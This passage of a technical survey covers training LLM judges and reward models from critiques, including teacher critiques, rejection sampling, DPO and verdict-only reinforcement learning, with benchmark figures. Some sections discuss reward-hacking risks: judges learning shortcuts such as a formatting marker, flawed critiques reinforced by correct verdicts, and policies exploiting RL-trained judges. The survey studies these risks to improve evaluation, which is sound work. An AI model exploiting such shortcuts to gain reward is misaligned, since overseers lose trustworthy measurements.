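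Critiques from the weakest teacher, LLaMA2-7B-Chat, did more harm than the averages suggest. With them, the LLaMA2-7B judge fell from 64.3% to 49.3% on Chat Hard, from 60.0% to 38.8% on safety and from 54.5% to 43.1% on reasoning. Its average held up only because it improved on the other two sets, where it had been doing far worse than guessing. The teacher was the same size as the judge and could teach it little. Ye and colleagues compared the critiques with GPT-4's and judged 63% of LLaMA2-7B-Chat's statements accurate, compared with 77% for Command R+.

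Accuracy is only part of a critique's quality. In one example, several models critiqued an answer to a user who had asked for uses for a paperclip. LLaMA2-7B-Chat criticized the answer on the grounds that other materials can also repair torn clothing, which is true but not a fault in the answer. Command R+ described the suggestions as creative, while LLaMA2-70B-Chat described them as fairly obvious. GPT-4-Turbo listed missing uses, such as pressing a reset button or ejecting a SIM card. General praise or blame could apply to almost any answer, so a specific omission is more useful to a judge for telling two answers apart.

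The effect of critiques also depends on the judge's earlier training. Training on critiques from any of the teachers lowered the Command R judge's scores on at least four of the five test sets, and even GPT-4-Turbo's critiques lowered its PandaLM score from 63.4% to 51.3%. The researchers suggest that the judge's earlier preference training had left less for critiques to improve. If so, the critiques mostly interfered with judgments it could already make.

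The paper is best known for its estimate that one good critique is worth 40 plain preference pairs. The estimate comes from RewardBench, where a Command-35B judge trained on 5,000 pairs with GPT-4-Turbo's critiques beat one trained without critiques on 200,000 pairs, 40 times as many. With critiques from Command R+, 5,000 pairs matched about 90,000 plain ones, a ratio of 18. With critiques from Command R or LLaMA2-70B-Chat, the ratio was about 12. The advantage also shrinks with more data. A judge trained on all 200,000 pairs with Command R+ critiques did about as well as the one trained without them.

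These ratios overstate what critiques contribute to training, because GPT-4-Turbo also examined every test answer. A developer using such a judge would have to run GPT-4-Turbo on every answer to be scored, which gives up the main advantage of a scalar judge. Critiques probably helped so much here, and not at all in the Auto-J comparison, because these judges received new information from a stronger model, whereas Auto-J had to write its critiques from its own knowledge.

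Later results fit that explanation. Liu, Wang and colleagues gave Gemma-2-27B, an open model from Google, lists of judging principles. It scored 59.1% on Chat Hard without principles, 64.0% with its own and 68.0% with GPT-4o's. GPT-4o, which already had that knowledge, gained only 1.7 points from the same lists. The researchers had kept only the principles that led GPT-4o to correct verdicts, so some information about the labels probably leaked into them and inflated both gains.

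The same team compared two judges built on Gemma-2-27B, a scalar judge and one that writes a critique before its score. Over four benchmarks, the scalar judge averaged 68.6 and the critique-writing judge averaged 68.7. The critique-writing judge scored 5.5 points higher on RMB but 4.3 points lower on a test of objective correctness.

### The teacher's ceiling and biases

A judge that imitates a teacher inherits its weaknesses, and the teachers in early studies had many. In *CriticEval*, GPT-4-turbo picked the better of two answers in both presentation orders only 57.3% of the time. Today's models are far better judges, so judges trained on their critiques can be better too, but those judges are still limited where the teacher can't tell which answer is right.

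A judge model can outperform the teacher whose judgments it was trained on. On a test with human labels, the largest JudgeLM agreed with people on 75.2% of pairs, compared with 66.5% for its teacher, GPT-4, in an earlier study. JudgeLM was also more consistent when the answers swapped places (91.4% against 85.8%). Training on swapped pairs can average out a teacher's random errors and its preference for one position, but not errors the teacher makes every time, such as rewarding length. Keeping only critiques whose verdicts match human labels removes some of those consistent errors from the verdicts, but the remaining critiques may still give false reasons.

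Tests can also hide inherited biases. The verdicts counted as correct in the main JudgeLM benchmark came from GPT-4, though the researchers checked and revised them. A judge that shares GPT-4's preferences will do well on such a test even if those preferences are biased.

### Imitating critiques without checking answers

Fine-tuning teaches a judge to write what a careful critic would write, which is easier than checking the response. Li and colleagues present an Auto-J critique of a salmon recipe as a success. The recipe says to grill the fish for 5 to 7 minutes, until it flakes easily with a fork, then turn it and cook it for another 3 to 4 minutes. Auto-J lists the lack of specific cooking times as a main shortcoming, then quotes the times. It also complains that the recipe doesn't explain how to tell when the fish is done, and recommends citing credible sources.

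The critique has the right form, with a balanced opening, a list of several faults and a score of 5. But two of its central claims are false or nearly so, and anyone who reread the recipe would notice. Human labels would not have caught this kind of error in training, because the source data had labels only for pairs of answers, and Auto-J learned to critique single answers from unfiltered GPT-4 text.

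Graders can miss such errors too. Both GPT-4 and human graders preferred Auto-J's critiques of single answers to GPT-4's. The human graders often called a tie, while GPT-4 rarely did. Li and colleagues suspect that the clear structure of Auto-J's critiques led GPT-4 to attend less to their content. Zhang and colleagues also list false statements in the teacher's text as an unresolved risk of their method.

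### Licence terms

Commercial providers commonly forbid customers to use a model's outputs to develop competing models. Whether a judge counts as a competing model depends on the wording of the terms and on how the judge is used, for example whether it only grades a company's own chatbot or supplies the rewards for training a rival model. Developers can avoid the question by using their own model as the teacher, as Cohere could with its Command models in the synthetic-critiques study, or an open model whose licence permits it, though either may be a weaker teacher.

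## Training on the judge's own critiques, selected by verdict

A developer without a stronger model to learn from can have the judge write its own training critiques and use the verdict labels to choose among them. This works because sampling is random, so a judge given the same pair of answers several times writes a different critique each time and does not always reach the same verdict.

As with a teacher's critiques, the developer samples several critiques from the judge itself for each labelled pair, say ten, and fine-tunes the judge on those that end in the labelled verdict. Researchers call this rejection sampling. Another version also keeps the critiques that end in the wrong verdict and applies DPO to pairs of one correct and one incorrect critique.

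The labels identify which of the judge's critiques ended in the correct verdict, but the data contains no examples of better reasoning than the judge can already produce. Training can therefore make its good critiques more frequent, but it can't easily produce a kind of critique that the judge never writes. Partly for this reason, several of the best-known designs still use a stronger model at some point.

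### Critique-out-Loud

*Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* (Ankner, Paul and colleagues, 2024) introduces CLoud, a hybrid of scalar and generative reward models. The model writes a critique of a single answer, and a value head then takes the question, answer and critique as input and outputs a score.

The researchers first fine-tune the model to imitate critiques from Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, a much larger open model. The model then writes its own critique of every answer in the dataset, and these replace the larger model's critiques. Finally, the researchers fit the value head with the Bradley-Terry loss on top of the model's own critiques. They also keep fine-tuning the model on those critiques so that it doesn't lose the ability to write them.

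This design keeps every critique in the training data, even one that praises the losing answer, and the label affects only the score. Its contribution is to replace the teacher's critiques with the judge's own before fitting the value head. When the judge is in use, the value head receives only the judge's critiques, which are less reliable than the teacher's. A value head fitted on the teacher's critiques would therefore rely too heavily on the judge's.

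An ablation confirms that the source of the critiques matters. On RewardBench, CLoud beat a scalar judge, which writes no critiques, by 4.65 points with 8 billion parameters and by 5.84 points with 70 billion. Training CLoud to score from the teacher's critiques instead of its own lowered its results by 5.60 and 3.03 points, which put the smaller model behind the scalar judge. In best-of-16 selection, CLoud's advantage was only 1.84 and 0.89 points, and the switch to teacher critiques lowered its results by 3.31 and 1.56 points, which put both sizes behind the scalar judge.

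Averaging the score over up to 16 critiques of the same answer helped only in the reasoning category, by at most 0.70 points. Even there, the gain was consistent only for solutions of one or two sentences. For longer solutions, accuracy fell with more than eight critiques.

Other teams that rebuilt CLoud found smaller gains. In the Critic-RM study described next, CLoud scored 87.6% on RewardBench, compared with 86.4% for a scalar judge trained on the same pairs. The original gains may have been larger because the 405-billion-parameter model supplied both the critiques and the verdict labels, and its critiques probably predicted its own preferences better than they would have predicted a person's. The original judges also started from base models, which had more to learn from a teacher than the instruction-tuned model in the later study.

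### Critic-RM

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, trained a judge without critiques from a teacher model. Their judge, Critic-RM, starts from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which can already write passable critiques when prompted. For each answer in a labelled pair, the model writes ten critiques, each with a score from 1 to 10. The researchers keep the pair only if the preferred answer's average score is higher.

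This filter compares the two answers' average scores and doesn't check each critique separately. If nine critiques give the preferred answer an 8 and the tenth gives it a 2, the average is 7.4, and the tenth critique is kept as long as the other answer averages less. A second step therefore narrows down the ten. In one variant, the same model rates each critique and the researchers keep the top two. In the other, the model writes summaries of the ten, on the theory that a fault most of them mention is more likely to be real.

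The judge then learns to write critiques and score answers in a single training run, but the two tasks need different amounts of training. Critique writing benefits from several varied critiques of each answer, whereas a scalar reward model tends to overfit if it sees the same pairs more than once. The researchers therefore changed the weight on each task over two passes through the data. In the first pass, only the critiques count towards the loss. In the second, the weight on critiques falls steadily from 1 to 0.1, while the weight on the score rises correspondingly.

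The paper's headline gain of 3.7% to 7.3% combines two comparisons. A scalar judge trained on the same pairs reached 86.4% accuracy on RewardBench, while the paper's judge reached 89.6% with summaries and 90.5% with ranking, a relative gain of 3.7% to 4.7%. The larger gains are over Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, which had not been trained as a judge. Most of the improvement over the scalar judge was in the safety category, where accuracy rose from 83.8% to more than 94%. In ordinary chat, accuracy fell slightly.

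Critic-RM also depended less on formatting than the scalar judge did. In RewardBench's mathematics problems, the correct solutions are mostly human-written and the wrong ones come from GPT-4, and the two groups format the final answer differently. When Yu and colleagues gave the wrong solutions the same format as the correct ones, the scalar judge's accuracy fell from 80.3% to 76.9%, while the two versions of Critic-RM each lost less than one percentage point.

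The ablation results appear only in charts, without exact figures. Training on all pairs without filtering gave poor results, especially on Chat Hard. The filter also removes mislabelled pairs, so better critiques may not be the only reason it helped. Skipping the ranking or summarizing step, keeping the weights constant, or training the score first also lowered accuracy.

*Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats the critiques of CLoud and Critic-RM mainly as a by-product of scoring, rather than as usable advice on how to improve an answer. However, Yu and colleagues did test Critic-RM's critiques as advice. They had a small model revise solutions from CriticBench, a set of reasoning problems with solutions from 17 models. The small model reached 74.3% accuracy with critiques from Critic-RM's summary variant and 67.0% with critiques from the untrained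 70-billion-parameter model. The gain is substantial, but it was measured only on problems with a correct answer, and the training data included mathematics pairs labelled by whether the solution was right. On commonsense problems, the trained judge's critiques were slightly less helpful than the untrained model's.

### Pairs of successful and failed critiques

Neither of these judges learns directly from bad critiques, but in *Direct Judgement Preference Optimization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues at Salesforce (2025) use them as the rejected responses in DPO. They sampled 20 critiques per prompt from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and sorted them by whether the verdict matched the label. They trained judges with 8, 12 and 70 billion parameters on 680,000 pairs of outputs. Only the largest judge started from the model that wrote the critiques, so the other two were learning from a larger teacher.

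The training data has three parts:

- In 70% of the pairs, a critique that ends in the labelled verdict beats one that ends in a different verdict.
- In 15%, the critiques are cut out and the correct verdict alone beats the wrong one. Like the extra loss on the verdict token in CompassJudger-2, this gives the verdict more weight in training.
- In the remaining 15%, the judge works backwards. It receives a critique and verdict and has to reconstruct the answers they describe. The original answers beat a weaker model's attempt at reconstruction.

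The loss combines DPO with ordinary fine-tuning on the winning output. The ablation measures the 8-billion-parameter judge's average accuracy over seven benchmarks of paired answers.

| Training of the 8-billion-parameter judge | Average pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 71.3% |
| Fine-tuning on winning outputs only | 73.2% |
| Full method without bare-verdict pairs | 76.3% |
| Full method without reconstruction | 80.3% |
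| Full method | 80.9% |

Fine-tuning on the successful outputs alone achieved only a fifth of the total gain, so most of it came from training that also used the failed outputs, which are usually thrown away. The bare-verdict pairs added 4.6 points, almost half of the gain, although they contain no critiques. The comparison includes no judge trained without the critique pairs, so it doesn't show how much those contributed.

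Writing a critique before giving a verdict seems to help the trained judges only a little when they choose between two answers. When Wang and colleagues told the 8-billion-parameter judge to skip the critique and answer at once, its pairwise accuracy fell only from 81.0% to 80.1%. Skipping the critique had a larger effect when the judge rated a single answer, lowering its correlation with the reference ratings from 0.68 to 0.58. Seeing two answers side by side apparently gives the judge much of what it would otherwise have to work out in writing.

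The results also suggest that learning from one's own output has limits. The 8-billion-parameter judge scored about 9 points higher than its starting model did with the best prompt the team tried. By the same comparison, the 70-billion-parameter judge, which had no stronger model to learn from, gained about 2 points. Some of the difference may be because the larger judge started from a higher level and had less room to improve.

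It also matters which model writes the losing critiques. In an earlier experiment, the team took the losing critiques from an 8-billion-parameter model and the winning ones from the 70-billion-parameter model. Compared with taking both from the larger model, this lowered pairwise accuracy by 1.3 points, and the share of verdicts that stayed the same when the answers swapped places fell from 85.9% to 80.7%. A weak model's critiques are probably too easy to recognize by their style, so the judge can learn to tell the two models apart instead of learning to tell good judging from bad.

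### When sampling produces no pair

If a judge gets an example right every time or wrong every time, it doesn't produce both a successful and a failed critique to pair. *Think-J* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) gets the missing critique from a second model, which is given a verdict and writes reasons for it. If the judge was right, the second model argues for the wrong answer, and its text becomes the losing critique. If the judge was wrong, the second model argues for the right answer, and its text becomes the winning critique. Both models are first trained on the same 707 examples, for which DeepSeek-R1 wrote the reasoning.

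In a 2025 preprint, Huang and colleagues compare this with pairs made by sampling alone. The second model raised RewardBench accuracy from 81.2% to 83.2% for a judge built on Llama-3-8B and from 81.7% to 83.3% for one built on Qwen2.5-7B. But this approach also has the problem of hinted critiques described in the previous section.

The same study trained several other judges on identical data, so the results help check the methods above. The table gives RewardBench accuracy. "Critique and verdict" means fine-tuning only on critiques whose verdict matched the label.

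| Starting model and training data | Fine-tuning on verdict only | Fine-tuning on critique and verdict | Scalar judge | CLoud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, HH-RLHF | 72.2% | 72.2% | 79.7% | 80.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, HelpSteer2 | 54.6% | 74.8% | 83.9% | 80.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HH-RLHF | 77.0% | 79.7% | 79.0% | 77.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HelpSteer2 | 83.5% | 79.8% | 77.3% | 77.3% |

Adding selected critiques to fine-tuning helped twice, made no difference once and hurt once. The largest gain, 20 points, reflects the verdict-only judge's poor score, which was well below the untrained model's 68.8%, more than any benefit from the critiques. CLoud beat the scalar judge in only one of the four settings, and by less than a point. Huang and colleagues suggest that the written critiques may add noise to the score. Their training sets were small (under 10,000 examples for HelpSteer2), so the value head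 had little data for learning when a critique was reliable.

According to Yu and colleagues, *Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) has the model generate the preference pairs as well as the judgments, instead of relying on human-labelled pairs. It then repeats the cycle of writing judgments and training on them. A judge built this way on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 83.9% on RewardBench after the first round, 86.0% after the second and 88.3% at the end.

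A later version of the self-taught judge had slightly higher RewardBench accuracy than Salesforce's 8-billion-parameter judge (90.0% against 88.7%), but its critiques scored lower. The Salesforce team tested critiques with MetaCritique, in which GPT-4 breaks a critique into short statements and checks each one. Of the self-taught judge's statements, 77.6% passed, compared with 83.0% for Salesforce's judge. Part of the gap may arise because the test asks for critiques of single answers, while the self-taught judge had trained only on pairs.

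### Ten critiques of one pair

All of these filters check only a critique's verdict, not its reasoning, so a lucky guess passes. The Salesforce team acknowledges that it did not check whether its training critiques supported their verdicts. It cites the MetaCritique results as evidence that this did no harm, since 93.1% of its largest judge's statements passed, against 83.2% for critiques written by people. These results are good evidence that the statements are mostly true, but weaker evidence that they explain why one answer is better than another, which MetaCritique does not measure because it tests single answers.

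Ankner and colleagues print an example in which CLoud ranks two solutions correctly but writes a wrong critique. The problem asks for the smallest number that is one less than twice its reciprocal, and the correct answer is −2. The losing solution makes a sign error and arrives at −1. CLoud's critique of it wrongly states that −1 is the only valid answer and mainly criticizes missing explanations. The value head still scored this solution lower, at −0.0149 compared with 0.0027 for the correct one. A filter that checked only the ranking would accept this critique as a good example.

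An example from the Salesforce paper shows how such critiques accumulate. A user wants a friendly e-mail to excuse an absence from a meeting, with a serious reason that won't lead to awkward questions. Answer A is a polished message claiming that NASA has picked the sender for a surprise mission. Answer B is shorter and clumsier and gives a transportation problem as the reason. The label is B, because the NASA story would lead to questions. Several older judges chose A and praised its creativity or tone.

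Suppose a judge writes ten critiques of this pair. Four point out the flaw in the NASA story and give the verdict to B. The other six miss the flaw and base their verdicts on something that matters much less. Three favor A because it is more polished, and three favor B because it is shorter. The filter removes the three critiques that favor A and keeps the other seven, three of which have the right verdict only by chance.

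The filter removes wrong verdicts but leaves the ratio of sound critiques to lucky ones at four to three, so a correct verdict is no more likely to rest on a good reason than before. Fine-tuning on the seven remaining critiques therefore teaches the judge to notice implausible excuses and also to prefer short e-mails. Sampling a hundred critiques instead of ten would produce more sound and lucky critiques in about the same proportion.

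DPO has the same problem. Matching each of the seven successes with each of the three failures gives 21 pairs, and in nine of them the preferred critique is a lucky one. Those nine pairs teach the judge that brevity is a better reason than polish, though neither should decide the verdict. In the other twelve, the preferred critique identifies the flaw, so the contrast is useful.

Critic-RM's filter would handle the example differently because its critiques score each answer separately. Chance can still decide whether the pair is kept, since an average score of 7.1 for B against 7.0 for A is enough. The later ranking step might remove the weak critiques, but it uses the same model that missed the flaw in six out of ten critiques.

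A developer could be stricter and keep only pairs on which nearly every critique reaches the correct verdict. If eight of ten critiques noticed the flaw and one of the other two reached the correct verdict by luck, only one of the nine surviving critiques would be lucky. But the judge already handles these pairs well, so it has the least to learn from them.

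## Reinforcement learning that rewards only the verdict

Rejection sampling and DPO train a judge on critiques it wrote before the training began. In reinforcement learning, the judge samples several critiques and verdicts for a labelled pair, training adjusts its parameters according to which verdicts match the label, and the adjusted judge writes the next batch. The judge gets no examples of good critiques. With a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, training makes every token of a rewarded rollout more probable, including the hundreds that make up the critique.

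### How GRPO turns verdicts into a training signal

Suppose GRPO samples eight rollouts from a judge for one pair, and six reach the labelled verdict. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is √(0.75 × 0.25), or about 0.433. Each rollout's advantage, which determines how strongly training reinforces or discourages it, is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation. The correct rollouts get (1 − 0.75) / 0.433, or about 0.58, and the wrong ones get (0 − 0.75) / 0.433, or about −1.73.

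The rarer outcome always gets the larger advantage in absolute value, so a wrong rollout in this group counts three times as much as a correct one. If only one of the eight had been correct, its advantage would have been 2.65, against −0.38 for each of the others.

If all eight verdicts are correct, every reward equals the mean of 1, so every advantage is zero. The judge learns nothing from the pair, even if one critique identified the decisive flaw and another was nonsense. It also learns nothing if all eight verdicts are wrong.

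GRPO assigns a rollout's advantage to every token in it. It also limits how far one update can change a token's probability, and most developers add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

The judge can learn a new way of critiquing because its samples differ. Suppose it recalculates the answer in half of its critiques of mathematics solutions, and these critiques reach the right verdict 90% of the time, compared with 60% for the rest. The average is 75%, as in the group above, so critiques that recalculate have an average advantage of about 0.35, and the rest have about −0.35. Over thousands of groups, the judge learns to recalculate more often.

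Rewarding only the verdict also reinforces any other habit that tends to accompany correct verdicts. While preparing data for RM-R1, Chen, Li and colleagues found that in about 30% of the Skywork preference dataset, every rejected answer contained a chat-formatting marker that the preferred answers lacked. A judge could have earned full reward on those pairs by looking for the marker, so the researchers removed the pairs.

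### J1 and its synthetic labels

In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained judges this way without human labels. Their 22,000 answer pairs use 17,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and 5,000 problems from the MATH dataset. For each WildChat prompt, a language model wrote a slightly different prompt and a good answer to it, and they used that answer as the rejected answer to the original. For example, one prompt asks whether a described arrangement of three objects in a line is possible. The arrangement is impossible in the original prompt but possible in the altered one, so a correct answer to the altered prompt is wrong for the original. For MATH, they used sampled solutions with wrong final results as the rejected answers.

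The table shows average accuracy over five benchmarks. EvalPlanner is an earlier judge that learned from the same data through two rounds of DPO.

| Starting model | Untrained | EvalPlanner (DPO) | J1 (reinforcement learning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 48.3% | 56.2% | 61.9% |
| Llama, 70 billion parameters | 64.3% | 73.2% | 75.0% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion parameters | 77.3% | – | 80.8% |

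Reinforcement learning beat DPO at both sizes, though by less for the larger model. The Qwen3 model probably gained less because it could already reason at length before judging. Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a scalar judge on the same pairs, starting from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. J1 beat the scalar judge on four of the five benchmarks, and its average score was 2.6 points higher.

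The gains were mostly on problems with a checkable answer. The PPE benchmark has one part with such problems and another with human preferences between chatbot answers. The 70-billion-parameter judge gained 7.2 points on the checkable part, but the published averages imply a gain of less than one point on human preferences. The synthetic labels may be the reason. A rejected WildChat answer is bad because it answers a different question, so the judge learns little from the labels about which of two relevant answers people would prefer.

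### Rewarding consistency

A pairwise judge that always chooses the first answer still receives a reward half the time if the better answer comes first in half the pairs. J1's training data therefore includes each pair in both orders. One variant rewards the judge only if it is right in both, so a judge that always chose the first answer would get no reward.

The researchers also trained a pointwise judge from the same pairwise labels. It scores each answer in a separate rollout, and both rollouts earn a reward if the answer labelled as better gets the higher score. The table compares the 8-billion-parameter judges on the checkable part of PPE. The last column gives the share of ties for the pointwise judge.

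| Training | Correct in one order | Correct in both orders | Verdict changes with order |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (pairwise) | 54.7% | 30.2% | 44.1% |
| Each pair in one random order | 58.3% | 38.3% | 36.7% |
| Each pair in both orders | 59.2% | 39.1% | 36.8% |
| Both orders, consistency reward | 58.4% | 43.9% | 28.7% |
| Pointwise | – | 53.8% | 9.4% |

Showing the judge both orders had almost no effect without the consistency reward. With it, the judge was right in both orders more often, although its accuracy in a single order fell slightly. The pointwise judge was right in both orders most often because it scores each answer separately, but its reward is less precise. A poor critique of the better answer still gets full reward if the other answer's score is even lower.

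### What the prompt contributes

Whitehouse and colleagues compared two prompts. The default asks the judge to think before giving its verdict, and the alternative asks it to write an evaluation plan and then carry it out. Each prompt did better on three of the six tests (counting the two parts of PPE separately), and the difference was never more than 2.3 points.

Differences of that size may be chance. In another experiment, the researchers added a negative reward for wrong verdicts. GRPO's normalization should make this change almost irrelevant, because rewards of 1 and −1 produce the same advantages as 1 and 0. But the judge's accuracy fell by 2.6 points on RM-Bench and by 6.3 points on FollowBenchEval, which has only 205 pairs. If the normalization worked as expected, two equivalent training runs can differ by that much.

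The paper describes J1 as learning to set out criteria and write its own reference answers. However, the default prompt asks for both, so reinforcement learning may have made these steps more useful rather than introduced them. J1 also rechecks its first assessment, which is better evidence of a step learned in training because the prompt doesn't mention it.

One of J1's printed critiques shows how rewarding only the verdict can reinforce flawed reasoning. The problem asks for the area of a right triangle with two equal sides, and the correct answer is 13. The losing solution multiplies the longest side by one of the shorter sides and halves the result, as if they were base and height, then makes an arithmetic slip and arrives at 26. J1 identifies both mistakes but calls the slip the key error, even though the solution would have given about 18.4 without it. Because the verdict is right,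 the reward would reinforce this misplaced emphasis along with the good observations.

### JudgeLRM and examples that need reasoning

In *JudgeLRM*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) examined where reinforcement learning helps most. They had GPT-4 rate how much reasoning it takes to judge each example in PandaLM, a test set with human labels, and grouped the examples by type of application. They then compared the original 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with two judges trained from it on the JudgeLM data, one through fine-tuning and one through reinforcement learning. They scored each model by F1, which combines precision and recall.

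| Application | Examples that need reasoning | Untrained | Fine-tuned | JudgeLRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office software | 6.7% | 59.7 | 74.9 | 74.9 |
| Social and professional networks | 11.5% | 50.1 | 58.4 | 60.2 |
| Search and information | 18.5% | 44.1 | 58.1 | 60.4 |
| Everyday tools | 24.2% | 57.2 | 60.8 | 65.0 |
| Entertainment and media | 28.7% | 57.0 | 62.5 | 67.0 |

Fine-tuning gained about 15 points on office software but only 4 to 6 on the two groups that needed the most reasoning. This trend is loose and rests on five groups, so it could easily be chance. The advantage of reinforcement learning over fine-tuning rises more regularly, from zero to 4.5 points as the share of reasoning examples grows.

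Part of that advantage may come from the order of the output. JudgeLRM reasons before it scores, but in the one fine-tuned response printed in the paper, the judge gives its scores first and explains them afterwards, as the original JudgeLM does. The comparison therefore changes both the training method and whether the judge reasons before scoring.

JudgeLRM's reward is more detailed than J1's. Ranking the two answers correctly adds 2 points, and ranking them wrongly subtracts 1.5. The judge can earn up to 1 more point for matching the labelled scores and 0.2 for scoring the answers at least as far apart as the label does. Removing these two extras lowered JudgeLRM's overall F1 on PandaLM from 75.1 to 70.4. When all eight rollouts rank the answers correctly, the extras still give GRPO differences in reward to learn from, because some rollouts will be closer to the labelled scores than others.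 The judge also gets a point for correct formatting, but none of the reward depends on the critique's content.

### Starting with or without a teacher

A developer can begin reinforcement learning directly from a general-purpose model or first fine-tune it on a teacher's critiques. Chen, Li and colleagues compared the two approaches on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model while developing RM-R1. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench. The detailed prompt listed there instructs the judge to solve reasoning problems itself before comparing the answers, and to write weighted criteria for everything else.

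| Training | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.8% | 74.3% | 86.8% | 86.3% | 85.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 92.5% | 81.5% | 89.7% | 94.4% | 89.5% |
| Reinforcement learning with detailed prompt | 92.3% | 82.6% | 91.6% | 96.3% | 90.8% |
| Teacher critiques, then reinforcement learning with detailed prompt | 95.3% | 83.1% | 91.9% | 95.2% | 91.4% |

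The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning alone is insufficient, but with a good prompt it produced 5.0 of the 5.6 points gained. The teacher's critiques mainly restored accuracy in ordinary chat, which reinforcement learning had lowered.

Starting with teacher critiques made more difference to how training went. When a 14-billion-parameter model trained without them, its own critiques grew steadily longer, and then the reward dropped sharply near the end. When training started with teacher critiques, the reward rose smoothly.

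The judges also used different criteria. When comparing two lists of sickle-cell symptoms, the judge without a teacher weighed relevance, coverage and clarity, and chose the longer list. RM-R1 put accuracy first and chose the other list, which was the labelled answer. But its reasoning was partly unsound, because it marked down the longer list in part for including vision loss, a recognized complication of the disease.

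DeepSeek-GRM, the judge from *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, was fine-tuned on its own critiques and then trained with reinforcement learning. In the results that Chen, Li and colleagues compiled, reinforcement learning raised the 27-billion-parameter judge's score from 84.5% to 86.0% on RewardBench and from 67.0% to 69.0% on RMB. Whitehouse and colleagues put its training data at about 1.27 million examples for fine-tuning and 237,000 for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-GRM scored 59.8% on the checkable part of PPE, barely ahead of the 8-billion-parameter J1, which scored 59.2% after training on 22,000 pairs.

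### TIR-Judge, with and without a teacher

*Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the same choice with TIR-Judge, which can write and run Python code while it evaluates an answer. One example asks for a letter written entirely in capitals that uses the letter O at least 40 times. An untrained Qwen3 judge without code counted 23 Os in the first answer and 20 in the second, but chose the second on the grounds that it had more. TIR-Judge ran code that counted 58 and 60 and showed that the second answer wasn't all in capitals, and it chose the first.

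One version of TIR-Judge starts with about 10,000 critiques from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which also had access to code. The other, TIR-Judge-Zero, has no teacher and starts with reinforcement learning. It then samples four rollouts per prompt and keeps at most one. That rollout must have the correct verdict, valid format and working code, and those with fewer tool calls are preferred. Another round of reinforcement learning starts from the original model fine-tuned on the rollouts that were kept.

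When comparing pairs, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 76.4% over six benchmarks if trained without a teacher and 75.2% if trained with one. The 8-billion-parameter model averaged 76.5% without a teacher and 76.7% with one. Gemini 2.5 Flash itself averaged 76.4% with code. Before training, the 4-billion and 8-billion models averaged 63.7% and 70.0%, so nearly all of the improvement was possible without a teacher. However, both models could already reason and write code before training, and a weaker model might have needed more help.

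Xu and colleagues also fine-tuned on selected rollouts without reinforcement learning, which brought only modest gains. This fits the limits of rejection sampling described in the previous section. Each extra round takes 8 to 12 hours on eight high-end GPUs.

Given these results, teacher critiques seem optional for accuracy but useful for stability. A small number can be enough, as it was for RM-R1 and for Huang and colleagues' judge, Think-J.

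### Advantages of the method

Reinforcement learning on verdicts needs only labels, which most preference datasets already contain. Developers can also produce labels automatically when answers can be checked or, as in J1, deliberately made worse. The judge also doesn't have to imitate anyone's reasoning, so the quality of a teacher's critiques doesn't limit how well it can judge. The 7-billion-parameter JudgeLRM learned from GPT-4's scores, yet it agreed with human labels on 78.3% of PandaLM examples, compared with 66.5% for GPT-4 in earlier work. The labels still limit the judge, because it is rewarded for reproducing any consistent error in them.

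Reinforcement learning can also help the judge unlearn bad shortcuts. Chen, Li and colleagues argue that filtered critiques include few cases where a superficial feature favors one answer and real quality favors another, because the filter removes critiques with wrong verdicts, which are more common in such cases. Fine-tuning on the remaining critiques does little to teach the judge to prefer quality to the shortcut. During reinforcement learning, the judge encounters the missing cases and loses reward when the shortcut leads it to the wrong verdict. The argument applies only to shortcuts that sometimes cause wrong verdicts, so it doesn't cover the chat-formatting marker in the Skywork data, which never did.

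Reinforcement learning that rewards only the verdict has substantially improved judges' accuracy. RM-R1 averaged 81.2% over three benchmarks, compared with 77.4% for the same starting model fine-tuned on the same data to give only the verdict. However, critiques can get worse under this reward even when verdicts improve, and policies have learned to exploit judges trained by reinforcement learning alone.

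### Failures in format, answer order and length

A program has to find the verdict in the judge's output before comparing it with the label. If the judge omits a tag or writes a score outside the allowed range, a rollout can receive no reward even though its critique favors the right answer. This looks like poor judgment in the training logs, so developers need to count unreadable outputs separately. Xu and colleagues did this and found that format errors fell only from 0.97% for the untrained model with code to 0.17% for TIR-Judge-Zero, far too little to explain its gains.

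Some developers add a reward for correct formatting, but this doesn't always help. It made no significant difference for RM-R1, whose starting models already followed the format, and it slightly lowered J1's scores on most benchmarks. TIR-Judge gives a correct verdict only a tenth of the full reward if the format is wrong or the code fails.

Developers can detect a judge's bias toward one position by swapping the answers and running the judge again. Overall accuracy can hide this bias. After training, JudgeLRM gave the same verdict in both orders for 84.5% of pairs, up from 77.1%. The share of pairs on which it favored the first answer fell from 13.0% to 5.4%, but the share on which it favored the second stayed at about 10%. The remaining bias was therefore more lopsided than before, and it favored the second answer.

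GRPO has particular trouble correcting extreme position bias. If a judge always chooses the first answer, its eight rollouts are either all correct or all wrong, depending on whether the better answer comes first, so every advantage is zero. Adding a consistency reward doesn't help because the judge never receives it. GRPO can only reduce the bias if the judge sometimes samples the other verdict.

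Critiques often grow longer during training, which is useful if the extra text contains extra checking. Rising length is a warning sign when accuracy on new pairs stays flat or falls. JudgeLRM tested a 0.2-point reward for reasoning longer than 120 tokens. The judge's agreement with human labels didn't change, and its F1 fell from 75.1 to 71.3. When J1 added a bonus for more varied sampling, the critiques became longer and more repetitive, and accuracy fell on all five benchmarks.

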